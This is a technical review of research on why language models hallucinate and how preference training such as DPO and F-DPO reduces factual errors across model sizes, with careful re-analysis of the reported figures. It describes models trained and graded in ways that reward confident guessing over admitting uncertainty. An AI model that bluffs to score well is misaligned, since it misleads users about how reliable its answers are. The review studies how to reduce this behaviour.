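### Why training and grading reward guessing

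*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident wrong answers to two stages of development. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The first stage is learning from raw text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot tell real birthdays from invented ones cannot reliably write real ones either. Their bound for a model without prompts is

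$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate when one uses its probabilities to classify statements from an even mixture of valid and false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the second term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and training on text tends to keep $\delta$ small.

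Model size affects the classification error, because a small model may be unable to represent a distinction that a large one can. But more parameters do not help with arbitrary facts that the training text barely covers. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. This limit is the same for models of any size trained on the same text. If preference training on other subjects produced many correct answers about facts that appear only once, this part of the theory would be wrong.

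The second stage is further training and testing. When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still beats "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The expected score from answering with confidence $p$ is then

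$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Models respond to such incentives. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it was 0, answering had a positive expected reward only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly abstained. This is consistent with incentives being the reason models guess.

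Annotators prefer confident answers, which creates a similar incentive in preference pairs, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this incentive affects both RLHF and DPO. It can cause more errors in a small model than in a large one. Suppose a small model lacks the knowledge to answer 55 of every 100 questions, a large one lacks it for 15, and each abstains on half of these. Training both to guess instead could add as many as 27.5 errors per 100 questions in the small model and 7.5 in the large one. Pairs that favour abstention would reduce errors, with more room for improvement in the small model.

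It is less clear whether small or large models learn more easily when to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for general readers, suggests that it can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little must judge how far to trust each answer. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can evaluate their own answers. Both could be true, since recognising an unknown language is much easier than spotting one doubtful date in a familiar subject. Studies that count wrong answers and refusals separately measure how abstention varies with size.

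### A toy model of the gain

A simple calculation can combine recall and abstention. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Before training, a model usually answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly. It can answer a further share $l$ in some samples, but its usual answer is wrong. The remaining share $u$ is unknown to it, and it guesses wrongly. Training turns a fraction $e$ of $l$ into correct answers and a fraction $a$ of $u$ into abstentions, so

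$$\text{absolute gain} = el + au, \qquad \text{relative error reduction} = \frac{el+au}{l+u}$$

Let $e$ be 0.4 and $a$ be 0.3 in both models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Usually correct before training ($k$) | 30% | 70% |
| Correct in some samples only ($l$) | 15% | 15% |
| Unknown ($u$) | 55% | 15% |
| Errors before training | 70% | 30% |
| Errors after training | 47.5% | 19.5% |
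| Absolute gain | 22.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Relative error reduction | 32% | 35% |
| Correct answers after training | 36% | 76% |
| Abstentions after training | 16.5% | 4.5% |

The absolute gain is more than twice as large in the small model. Both models give six more correct answers per hundred questions, so the whole difference comes from abstention. The relative reductions are close because each is an average of $e$ and $a$, weighted by how many of the model's errors are of each kind. With these values, the relative reduction must lie between 30% and 40% at any model size. To match the small model's gain of 22.5 points, the large model would have to eliminate three quarters of its errors.

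Two sound experiments on the same pair of models could report opposite trends, depending on the test format and on what training teaches. On a multiple-choice test that does not allow abstention, $a$ is zero and both models gain six points, which is a relative reduction of 9% for the small model and 20% for the large one. If training teaches only abstention, $e$ is zero and the reductions are 24% and 15%.

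Calderon and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the assumption that $l$ is the same at both sizes. If we use their stored but unrecalled facts for $l$ and the facts not stored for $u$, and keep $e$ and $a$ the same, the smallest Gemma 3 model would show the biggest fall in errors and the smallest rise in correct answers. Errors would fall by 31 points at 1B, 30 at 4B, 27 at 12B and 23 at 27B, while correct answers would rise by 5, 13, 16 and 16 points.

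An $e$ of 0.4 may also be too high. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on facts in their natural proportions, the model correctly answered only about 14% of the test questions that it had previously got right only under random sampling. If $e$ is low everywhere, most of the fall in errors comes from abstention, and small models gain more on both measures. If $e$ rises with size, as the step-by-step reasoning results weakly suggest, larger models gain more correct answers.

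The toy model also leaves out unnecessary refusals. In the experiment with "I don't know" labels, Gekhman and colleagues' model went from 57% wrong answers to 22%, but its correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. If preference training made each model in the table decline a tenth of the questions it usually answers correctly, the small model would lose three correct answers per hundred questions and still have a net gain. The large model would lose seven, one more than it gained.

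Researchers can check this account by sampling many answers to each question before training, sorting the questions into the three groups, and recording which group each new correct answer comes from. Many new correct answers in the unknown group would mean either that the sampling had missed stored facts or that training had taught new ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

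## Experiments that train one model family at several sizes

The theory is hard to check on models from different developers because they differ in training text and design as well as size. Training several sizes of one family with the same recipe removes many of these differences. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family suits this purpose because it has seven sizes between 0.5B and 72B parameters. Its models still differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so a trend across them is not an effect of size alone, as Canale notes.

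*TrueBrief*, by a team at JPMorgan, gave four sizes of Qwen2.5 the same preference training and measured how far their errors fell. Canale's study instead set an error rate and measured how much training each size needed to reach it.

### Faithful summaries after the same training

In each *TrueBrief* preference pair, the preferred response was a reference summary of a news article, and the rejected response was an altered version of that summary. To alter it, the researchers used software to find names and other specifics, and a language model to replace them with similar but false ones. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote one or more sentences, adding details that the article did not support.

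The two versions share much of their content, which largely cancels in the DPO gradient, so the training concentrates on the errors. The results depended heavily on how the researchers made those errors. On the 0.5B model, false specifics combined with light rewriting gave a faithfulness score of 77%, compared with 73% from SFT. False specifics alone gave 71%, as did false specifics combined with heavy rewriting, so both did worse than SFT.

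The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 for 10 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set. GPT-4o split each summary into single statements and checked each one against the article. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that the article supports. In the table, "untrained" means the released chat model before this training.

| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
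|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, untrained | 72% | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| Faithfulness after SFT | 73% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Faithfulness after DPO | 77% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| Absolute gain from DPO over untrained | 5 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Relative error reduction over untrained | 18% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Absolute gain from DPO over SFT | 4 points | 2 points | 0 | 0 |

DPO's absolute gain fell from 5 points to 1 as model size increased, and its advantage over SFT had disappeared by 3B. The researchers' conclusion that DPO helps small models most holds on these two measures. But the relative error reduction was roughly the same across sizes, and the change in log-odds ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 with no clear trend. The 7B model started with only 5 points of error, so losing about the same share of its errors as the 0.5B model gave it a smaller absolute gain.

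These percentages are imprecise because the error rates were rounded. At 7B, the error rate could have been between 4.5% and 5.5% before training and between 3.5% and 4.5% after it, so the true reduction could be between zero and 36%. At 0.5B, the reduction could be between 15% and 21%.

A fuller table in the same paper adds standard deviations, but it also gives different scores for the 0.5B model, 74% before training and 75% after SFT. By those scores, DPO removed about 12% of the model's errors, the smallest share at any size. The standard deviation of its score after DPO is 4 points, more than the 3-point gain. At 1.5B, the standard deviations are 2 to 3 points, compared with a 5-point gain. The 7B result comes from a single experiment. These data are too noisy to show whether the share of errors removed rises or falls with model size.

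The scoring method also has a ceiling below 100%. It gave an average score of 97% to 651 summaries in which human annotators had found no hallucination. If GPT-4o wrongly rejects about 3% of statements at every size, the 7B model had only about 2 points of real error before preference optimisation. Subtracting 3 points from every error rate changes the relative reductions to 20%, 31%, 33% and 50%, so the larger models would gain proportionally more. However, the 50% figure rests on a single rounded percentage point, and the 97% comes from summaries by other models.

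### What SFT and DPO each contributed

SFT alone removed about 4% of the errors at 0.5B, 16% at 1.5B, 22% at 3B and 20% at 7B. The larger models apparently learned to be faithful by imitating good summaries, while the smallest improved much more when training also included bad ones. The choice of preference method also mattered less in larger models. Two versions of DPO that set several rejected summaries against each preferred one scored 3 to 4 points below ordinary DPO at 0.5B, 1 to 2 points below at 1.5B, and at most 1 point below at 3B.

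A model can raise its faithfulness score by writing less, since a shorter summary has fewer statements to get wrong. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4o to rate completeness, and used the average of the two scores as their main measure. On this measure, the 7B model improved most over its untrained version, from 0.80 to 0.86, though SFT alone had already brought it to 0.85. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.65 at 0.5B, from 0.73 to 0.75 at 1.5B and from 0.79 to 0.82 at 3B.

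The smallest and largest models improved in different ways. The 0.5B model mostly made fewer unsupported statements, and its completeness rose only from 2.57 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The 7B model covered more of the article, raising its completeness from 3.30 to 3.80, but stayed about as faithful as before, so a faithfulness score alone does not measure most of its improvement.

### The training needed to reach 10% false answers

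Canale registered the protocol, code and decision rules before running the main experiment. It used the base versions of Qwen2.5, trained only on raw text, at all seven sizes. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the model's answer was the option letter it gave the higher probability. Training and test questions came from different categories. Canale trained every size the same way, using QLoRA at rank 16 and batches of 32 examples, and tested the models regularly during training. Each size had three runs, except 72B, which had one.

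This was not preference optimisation. One training item asks whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B, and the training target is simply B. Training on the correct letter is SFT. The result is therefore indirect evidence about DPO, although the two losses are closely related in this format. If the model gives almost all its probability to the two letters, the supervised loss on the correct one is

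$$-\log p_w = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{p_l}\right)$$

while the DPO loss on the same pair of letters would be

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{p_l} - \log\frac{q_w}{q_l}\right]\right)$$

Apart from $\beta$, the DPO and supervised losses differ only in the reference model's term, which affects how much each question counts. The supervised loss gives a question a weight of $1-p_w$, where $p_w$ is the probability the model gives the correct letter. A question with a probability of 0.95 starts with a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.2 starts with a weight of 0.8. DPO starts both at 0.5. Supervised training therefore concentrates on a large model's few mistakes from the start, so a large model might need more examples under DPO than it did in Canale's experiment.

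Canale summarised the results with a power law,

$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $B$ is the computation needed to reach the target, and $a$ is a constant. An exponent of 0 means that every size needs the same amount of computation. Since each example costs computation in proportion to $N$, the number of examples needed grows as $N^{\alpha-1}$. An exponent of 1 would mean that every size needs the same number of examples.

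For truthfulness, the exponent was −0.05, with a 95% interval of −0.39 to 0.22. A model ten times larger needed about 9% as many examples, so the total computation was nearly the same. Resampling the test questions and allowing for the study's several analyses widened the interval to between −0.73 and 0.63. Even at the top of this range, larger models would need fewer examples.

| Truthfulness fit | Exponent | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
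|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 9% as many |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 15% as many |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 43% as many |
| Qwen2.5, all sizes, halving the starting error | 0.57 | 37% as many |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | −0.53 | 3% as many |

Much of the advantage came from including models below 7B. When Canale left them out, the exponent rose to 0.63, and its interval, 0.07 to 1.19, then included the possibility that size makes no difference to the number of examples. Canale had not preregistered this exploratory analysis.

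The 0.5B model often missed the target because training corrected its answers but also lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by more than the 2 points the rules allowed. The other sizes did not lose capability in this way. Canale ran a parallel experiment on stated dispositions, with questions such as whether the model would like to run its own small country. Across both experiments, only one of the 0.5B model's six runs met its target.

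The loss fits the theory that learning unfamiliar facts damages existing knowledge. The 0.5B model started with 53% false answers, no better than guessing, so many of the training questions were probably unfamiliar to it. However, Canale used the same learning rate at every size, and a rate too high for the smallest model could have done the same damage. Repeating the 0.5B runs at several learning rates would help separate these explanations.

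### The head start of larger models

At 72B, the model gave 12% false answers before training, only 2 points above the target. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 2 points would be about 16 answers, and Canale tested on only some of them. The 0.5B model had 43 points to go. A simple calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose that every $h$ training examples halve a model's error rate, and that $h$ is the same at every size. To get from a starting error $e_0$ to a target $t$, a model then needs

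$$D = h \log_2 \frac{e_0}{t}$$

examples. With a target of 10%, the small model needs 2.4$h$ and the large one 0.26$h$. The small model would need nine times as many examples even though both learn equally fast.

Canale tested for this by changing the target to half of each model's starting error, which is about 27% false answers at 0.5B and 6% at 72B. Measured the same way for both targets, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. In the simple calculation, a ninefold difference between 0.5B and 72B corresponds to about 0.45 in the exponent, close to the rise of 0.48 Canale found. The calculation uses only the two end points and assumes that errors fall at a constant rate, but it suggests that the head start explains much of the original advantage.

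Some advantage may remain after this correction. An exponent of 0.57 still means that a model ten times larger needs only 37% as many examples to halve its errors, but the interval runs from 0.10 to 1.00, so the saving could be much larger or zero. The experiment on stated dispositions gives some independent support. Between 37% and 48% of answers were risky before training, with no clear trend by size, so the larger models had no clear head start. The exponent there was 0.48 for the fixed target and 0.44 for halving the starting rate.

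Canale then repeated the truthfulness experiment on Qwen3, a newer family, using five base models from 0.6B to 14B. The exponent was −0.53 (interval −1.33 to 0.00), close to the −0.41 for Qwen2.5 over the same range. In Qwen3, the conclusion that larger models need less training relative to their size also held with the halving target and without the smallest model. The 0.6B model never met the original target because, like Qwen2.5 0.5B, it lost capability during training. The replication supports the trend at small sizes, but it does not test models above 14B, where the evidence for savings in Qwen2.5 is weaker.

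### Whether the training taught facts

The training and test questions in Canale's study covered different categories, so the models could not have improved just by memorising the answers. Training on dispositions also reduced false answers on TruthfulQA by 14 points on average across sizes, although questions about wanting power contain no information about TruthfulQA topics such as Nobel Prizes or broken mirrors. Training on truthfulness, in turn, reduced risky answers by 16 points.

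Practice with the two-option format is one possible explanation, but probably not the full one. Canale also used two-option questions to train the models to resist sycophancy, which changed the other two measures by no more than 2 points on average. But the training target there was the model's own answer to the same question without the user's opinion, so there was less reason for its other answers to change.

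A more likely explanation is that training on truthful or safe answers teaches a base model to respond like a careful assistant instead of continuing web text. A larger model would then have more correct answers to give. This agrees with the theory that fine-tuning mainly helps a model state what it already knows, but the experiment does not prove it. Canale did not test free-form answers, and a model that learns to choose the more cautious-sounding option would also score better. Testing the trained models on plain factual questions, where neither answer sounds more cautious, would show whether they recall facts better or have only changed their style.

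### Recognising hallucinations

Preference training can also teach a model to judge text it did not write. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1B and 3B parameters to label answers as hallucinated or not. It used DPO with LoRA adapters on examples from HaluEval and MedHallu, a medical counterpart. The researchers scored the hallucinated examples with a separate fact-checking model and trained first on those that were easiest to recognise.

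On three other question-answering datasets, the 3B model's average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 59.2%, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.9%. Training therefore cut the model's average error rate by about a tenth, but left it at about 41%. If hallucinated and correct answers are equally common in these datasets, the untrained model was barely better than guessing. The gain ranged from 2.5 points on biomedical questions to 6.4 points on questions about Covid-19.

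*TrueBrief* compares three model sizes. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to detect hallucinations in other models' summaries, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that were correct. Using the fine-tuned model instead of the untrained one raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.44 at 0.5B, from 0.44 to 0.45 at 1.5B and from 0.43 to 0.45 at 3B. The smallest model again gained most in absolute terms. But while the share of hallucinations found at 0.5B rose from 45% to 75%, the number of false alarms nearly doubled, so much of the gain may come from the classifier raising more alarms overall.

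The researchers also had each fine-tuned model's classifier detect hallucinations in that model's own summaries. F1 fell from 0.81 at 0.5B to 0.68 at 1.5B and 0.56 at 3B, and they concluded that the errors of more faithful models are harder to detect. But F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are, and of 100 test summaries, 76 counted as hallucinated at 0.5B, 52 at 1.5B and 31 at 3B. A detector that flagged every summary would score 0.86, 0.68 and 0.47. The classifier scored 0.05 below this baseline at 0.5B, matched it at 1.5B and scored 0.09 above it at 3B, so the results do not support the researchers' conclusion.

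### Same-family results with general preference data

*TrueBrief* and Canale both used training data designed to correct errors. General preference pairs can instead increase errors, possibly more in smaller models. When Chaduvula and colleagues ran standard DPO on Gemma 2, the hallucination rate rose from 9.8% to 14.2% in the 2B model and from 7.2% to 9.2% in the 9B model. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

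SFT can also cause much of the change that appears to come from preference training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the models tested, after either DPO or RLHF. SFT caused most of the fall. If a sweep across model sizes compares only the original and final models, an effect of size on SFT could therefore look like an effect of size on DPO.

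In *AMoPO*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied a related preference method to Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B. They reported TruthfulQA scores only at 14B, so the results don't show how gains on that benchmark vary with model size.

### Fixing the training or fixing the target

TrueBrief and Canale measured different things, so their results don't conflict. TrueBrief found a roughly constant relative error reduction across model sizes. It made 10 passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint, so it measured only how far the error rate could fall. Canale found that larger models needed fewer examples, but it stopped each run soon after the model reached the target, so it measured only speed.

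Both findings could hold for the same models. Suppose training can remove at most a quarter of the errors at any size, but the larger model needs only a third as many preference pairs to achieve most of that reduction. An experiment with a few hundred pairs would find that the larger model gains proportionally more, while one with tens of thousands would find no difference. Differences in the amount of data are therefore one reason studies could report different size trends.

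Keeping the training the same at every size is closer to what users do, since they usually have one dataset and want to know what it will achieve. However, one recipe may not suit every size equally well. TrueBrief tested seven values of $\beta$ on the 1.5B model and used the best one at every size. The 1.5B model also had the largest relative error reduction. The choice of $\beta$ probably explains little of this, since all seven values gave scores within 2 points of each other, but the learning rate and number of passes over the data could favour one size in the same way.

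Fixing the target shows how much data a model needs to be good enough for a particular use. It also captures differences in learning speed that a test at the end of training would miss. But a model that never meets the target gives only a lower limit on the data it needs, and the results can depend heavily on where the researcher sets the target, as the change from −0.05 to 0.57 shows.

Neither study directly shows whether DPO improves factual recall more in small or large models. TrueBrief used DPO, but its summarisation task tested faithfulness to an article, not recall. Canale tested beliefs about the world, but it used SFT and questions that did not let the model abstain. A more direct experiment would apply factuality-labelled DPO to every size of one family and test each model repeatedly during training until its error rate stopped falling. This would show how quickly and how much each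 size improved. The tests would need free-form questions that let the model decline to answer.

Such an experiment need not be expensive. Canale's 67 main runs took 68 hours of GPU time, and the whole project, including development and the replication, cost about $360. DPO would take more computing time per example because it processes two answers and compares the policy model with a reference model. Testing could add even more time, because free-form answers take longer to generate and grade than a choice between two letters, and testing already took 45% to 71% of the computing time at 3B and above in Canale's study.

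## Experiments that compare factuality training across model families

Chaduvula and colleagues tested factuality-labelled DPO on seven open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1B to 14B parameters. They concluded that larger models gained more, whereas *TrueBrief*, which tested one family, found that DPO improved faithfulness most in small models.

### How F-DPO labels and reorders the pairs

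Their method, F-DPO, needs only a label for each response marking it as factual or not. The researchers started with Skywork Reward-Preference, a collection of about 80,000 pairs that people and models had ranked, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each response as factual or hallucinated. They told it to label a response as hallucinated if it was vague, unverifiable or missing a critical fact, even if it contained nothing false. To get more hallucinated examples, they had a model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors.

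When the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, the researchers swapped the two, a step they call label flipping. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 prefer a factual response to a hallucinated one. Both responses are factual in another 15,000 and hallucinated in the remaining 10,000, and these 25,000 pairs keep their original order.

The researchers trained all seven models with QLoRA for three passes through the data, at a learning rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. For comparison, they also ran standard DPO on the pairs in their original order.

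### What a margin of 100 does

F-DPO also changes the loss, by subtracting a fixed margin $\lambda$ from some pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the separation between the two answers, as in standard DPO. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used a margin of 100.

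The margin changes the weight of each pair's gradient to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h - m))$ but does not change its direction. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report $\beta$, so the table uses 0.1, a common choice. It shows the weight of a pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer.

| $m$ | Standard DPO | Margin of 20 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
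| 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Long answers can easily reach an $m$ of 20. If both answers have 200 tokens (words or parts of words), $m$ reaches 20 when the probability of each preferred token rises by just 5% and that of each rejected token falls by 5%. Standard DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.12. With a margin of 100, the weight is still 0.9997, more than eight times as high.

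The 20,000 pairs that contrast a fact with a falsehood therefore keep almost their full weight throughout training, while the other 25,000 lose weight as they would under standard DPO. For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO nearly removes the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found they needed to keep models from degenerating. No model in the study showed obvious signs of degenerating, and the judge rated all seven more helpful on the main test after F-DPO. The weight cannot exceed 1, which also explains why the researchers saw diminishing returns from margins above 100.

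Chaduvula and colleagues found that larger models responded more strongly to changes in the margin, and their explanation is that larger models have more stored knowledge to elicit. Faster learning could also explain the result. Canale's results suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn the same task. If they also separate preference pairs sooner, standard DPO will stop learning from those pairs sooner, and the margin will restore more of the lost weight. Tracking $m$ during training at each size would help distinguish the two explanations.

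### Hallucination rates before and after training

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations. As before, "untrained" means the released chat model.

| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO | Absolute gain from F-DPO | Relative error reduction from F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.2 points | 31% |
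| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | −1.8 points | −18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 10.0 points | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 10.4 points | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 34.0 points | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 0.4 points | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 6.4 points | 89% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse. The two it helped, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B, had by far the highest errors before training. They also gave the most unhelpful answers at that stage, with the judge rating 45% and 49% of their answers inadequate. A model with such general problems can probably improve by moving towards almost any preferred answer, even if the preference pairs do nothing for accuracy. With only two such models, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

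Some of the changes are also small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 questions. If we treat the answers before and after training as independent samples, the changes from standard DPO exceed the 95% margin of error only for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The apparent benefit at 1B shrank when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The average rate after standard DPO was 41.3%, only 1.9 points below the rate before this training.

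Most of the harm seems to have come from pairs that favoured the hallucinated answer. The researchers retrained five of the models with standard DPO on the swapped pairs, without a margin. All five hallucinated less than with the original order, and only Llama-3-8B remained above its untrained rate, by 0.2 points. However, they had balanced the mix of factual and hallucinated labels before swapping any pairs. This may have made pairs that favoured the hallucinated answer more common than in ordinary preference data, in which case standard DPO would usually do less harm than it did here.

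### Whether larger models gained more

The evidence for this claim depends on the measure. Across the seven models, size has a rank correlation of 0.50 with relative error reduction and −0.18 with absolute gain. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.79 with this few models.

Model family predicts the relative reduction in errors better than model size does. The reduction was 55% to 89% in the Qwen models, 31% to 40% in the Llama models and −18% to 6% in the Gemma models. Starting error rates don't explain these differences. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B both started at 7.2%, but F-DPO removed almost none of Gemma's errors and almost all of Qwen's.

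F-DPO's effect differed widely between the two 8B models. It removed 40% of the errors in Llama-3-8B and 80% in Qwen3-8B, a much wider gap than the one between Llama's 1B and 8B models. But Qwen3-8B's starting error may not reflect its factual knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the untrained model hallucinated in only 1.7% of its answers, the second-lowest rate of the seven models, compared with 42% on the main test. Only 4% of its AlpacaEval answers were inadequate, compared with 49% on the main test. Something about the main test seems to have affected this model in particular. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering by default, so a length limit may have cut off many answers. Whatever the cause, some of the 34-point gain probably came from fixing a problem other than missing or unstated facts.

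Among the Llama models, the 8B model had a larger relative reduction than the 1B model but a smaller absolute gain, at 10.4 points compared with 13.2. The changes in log-odds were close, at 0.65 for 8B and 0.57 for 1B. With 500 questions, the 95% interval for the relative reduction is about 18% to 41% at 1B and 23% to 54% at 8B, so the two models may have gained equally. They also belong to different releases, Llama 3.2 for 1B and Llama 3 for 8B.

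Gemma gives the cleanest comparison of sizes, since both models are from the Gemma 2 release. F-DPO raised the 2B model's hallucinations from 49 to 58 in 500 answers and lowered the 9B model's from 36 to 34. Neither change is larger than the margin of error. F-DPO did better than standard DPO at both sizes, but mostly because standard DPO had made the models worse.

Still, the relative reduction rose with size in every family, from 31% to 40% in Llama, from −18% to 6% in Gemma, and from 55% to 80% to 89% in Qwen. If size made no difference, this pattern would appear in all three families by chance about one time in 24. That modestly supports the researchers' claim, whether one measures from the untrained model or from standard DPO. The support is weaker than it looks, because the three Qwen models are from different generations and the middle one is the unusual Qwen3-8B. Without that model,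 the pattern would appear by chance one time in eight.

Chaduvula and colleagues claim only that larger models gain more from the margin, not from F-DPO as a whole. Testing this requires comparing F-DPO with standard DPO on the same swapped pairs, which they did for only five models, all with at least 7B parameters.

| Model | Swapped pairs, no margin | Swapped pairs, margin of 100 | Relative error reduction from the margin |
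|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 17.6% | 8.2% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 15.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 6.8% | −6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 0.8% | 78% |

Without the 1B and 2B models, the table has no small model to compare with the large ones. Qwen is the only family with more than one size. When the researchers used the margin without swapping pairs, they reported identical results for Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B on all three measures: a factuality score of 7.14, a hallucination rate of 15.0% and a win rate of 0.66. This is another reason for caution, since the match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

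The researchers make the opposite claim about helpfulness, that smaller models gained most. Their examples are Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B is larger than three of the other models. The results within Llama do not support this claim either, since F-DPO raised the helpfulness score over standard DPO by 1.0 point for the 1B model and 1.1 points for Llama-3-8B.

The amount of data could also change the trend. With a quarter of the pairs, Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate fell only to 5.0%, a 31% reduction, the same as the 1B model achieved with all 45,000 pairs. With half the pairs, the 14B model's rate fell to 1.2%. The researchers varied the amount of data only for the 14B model, so it is unclear whether the 1B model would have improved further with more.

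### Results on other tests

The main test favours F-DPO because its questions came from the same collection as the training data, and the same model labelled the pairs and graded the answers. The improvement almost disappeared on AlpacaEval, where the average hallucination rate of the seven models fell from 3.5% to 3.1%. The smallest model had the largest absolute gain, from 11.0% to 9.0%, while Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most of the models made too few errors on AlpacaEval to improve much, so it is a poor test of which sizes gain most.

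Standard DPO had a clearer effect on AlpacaEval, where it raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models. The biggest increase was in Llama-3.2-1B, from 11.0% to 15.0%, though standard DPO had slightly lowered this model's rate on the main test.

The researchers ran TruthfulQA only on Qwen2.5-14B, so its results can't show how model size affects the gain. F-DPO raised the share of correct answers on MC1 from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. F-DPO cut this model's errors by 17% on TruthfulQA, compared with 89% on the main test.

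The judge's factuality scores also reflected more than agreement with facts. For a prompt that asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini scored an answer that complied 1 out of 10 for factuality and one that refused 9 out of 10. Some of the fall in hallucinations on the main test may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests. The judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of outputs, but Chaduvula and colleagues do not report this correlation separately for each model size.

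### Biography experiments from 7B to 70B

Other researchers have used factuality-labelled DPO on one or two model sizes at a time, usually testing it on short biographies. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten biographies of each person from Llama-1 7B and checked every claim against Wikipedia. They then paired the biographies and marked the one with the higher share of correct claims as preferred. After SFT, they trained Llama-1 7B and Llama-2 7B on these pairs.

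The error rate on biographies fell from 43% to 19% in Llama-1, a relative reduction of 56%, and from 30% to 11% in Llama-2, a reduction of 65%. On medical questions, the reductions were 21% for Llama-1 and 41% for Llama-2. Llama-2 therefore improved proportionally more on both tasks, although the two models were the same size. When the researchers started from the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which had already been through RLHF, the reduction on biographies was only 33%. They tested no other sizes, but suggested that larger models might reduce hallucinations further.

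Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used both 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2. At 7B, DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by accuracy, raised the share of correct facts from 38% to 42%. When the preferred biographies were instead ones the model had written with the help of retrieved documents, training lowered the share to 24%, even though these biographies were more accurate. The result fits the theory that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to invent details, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether preference pairs of this kind do less harm at 70B.

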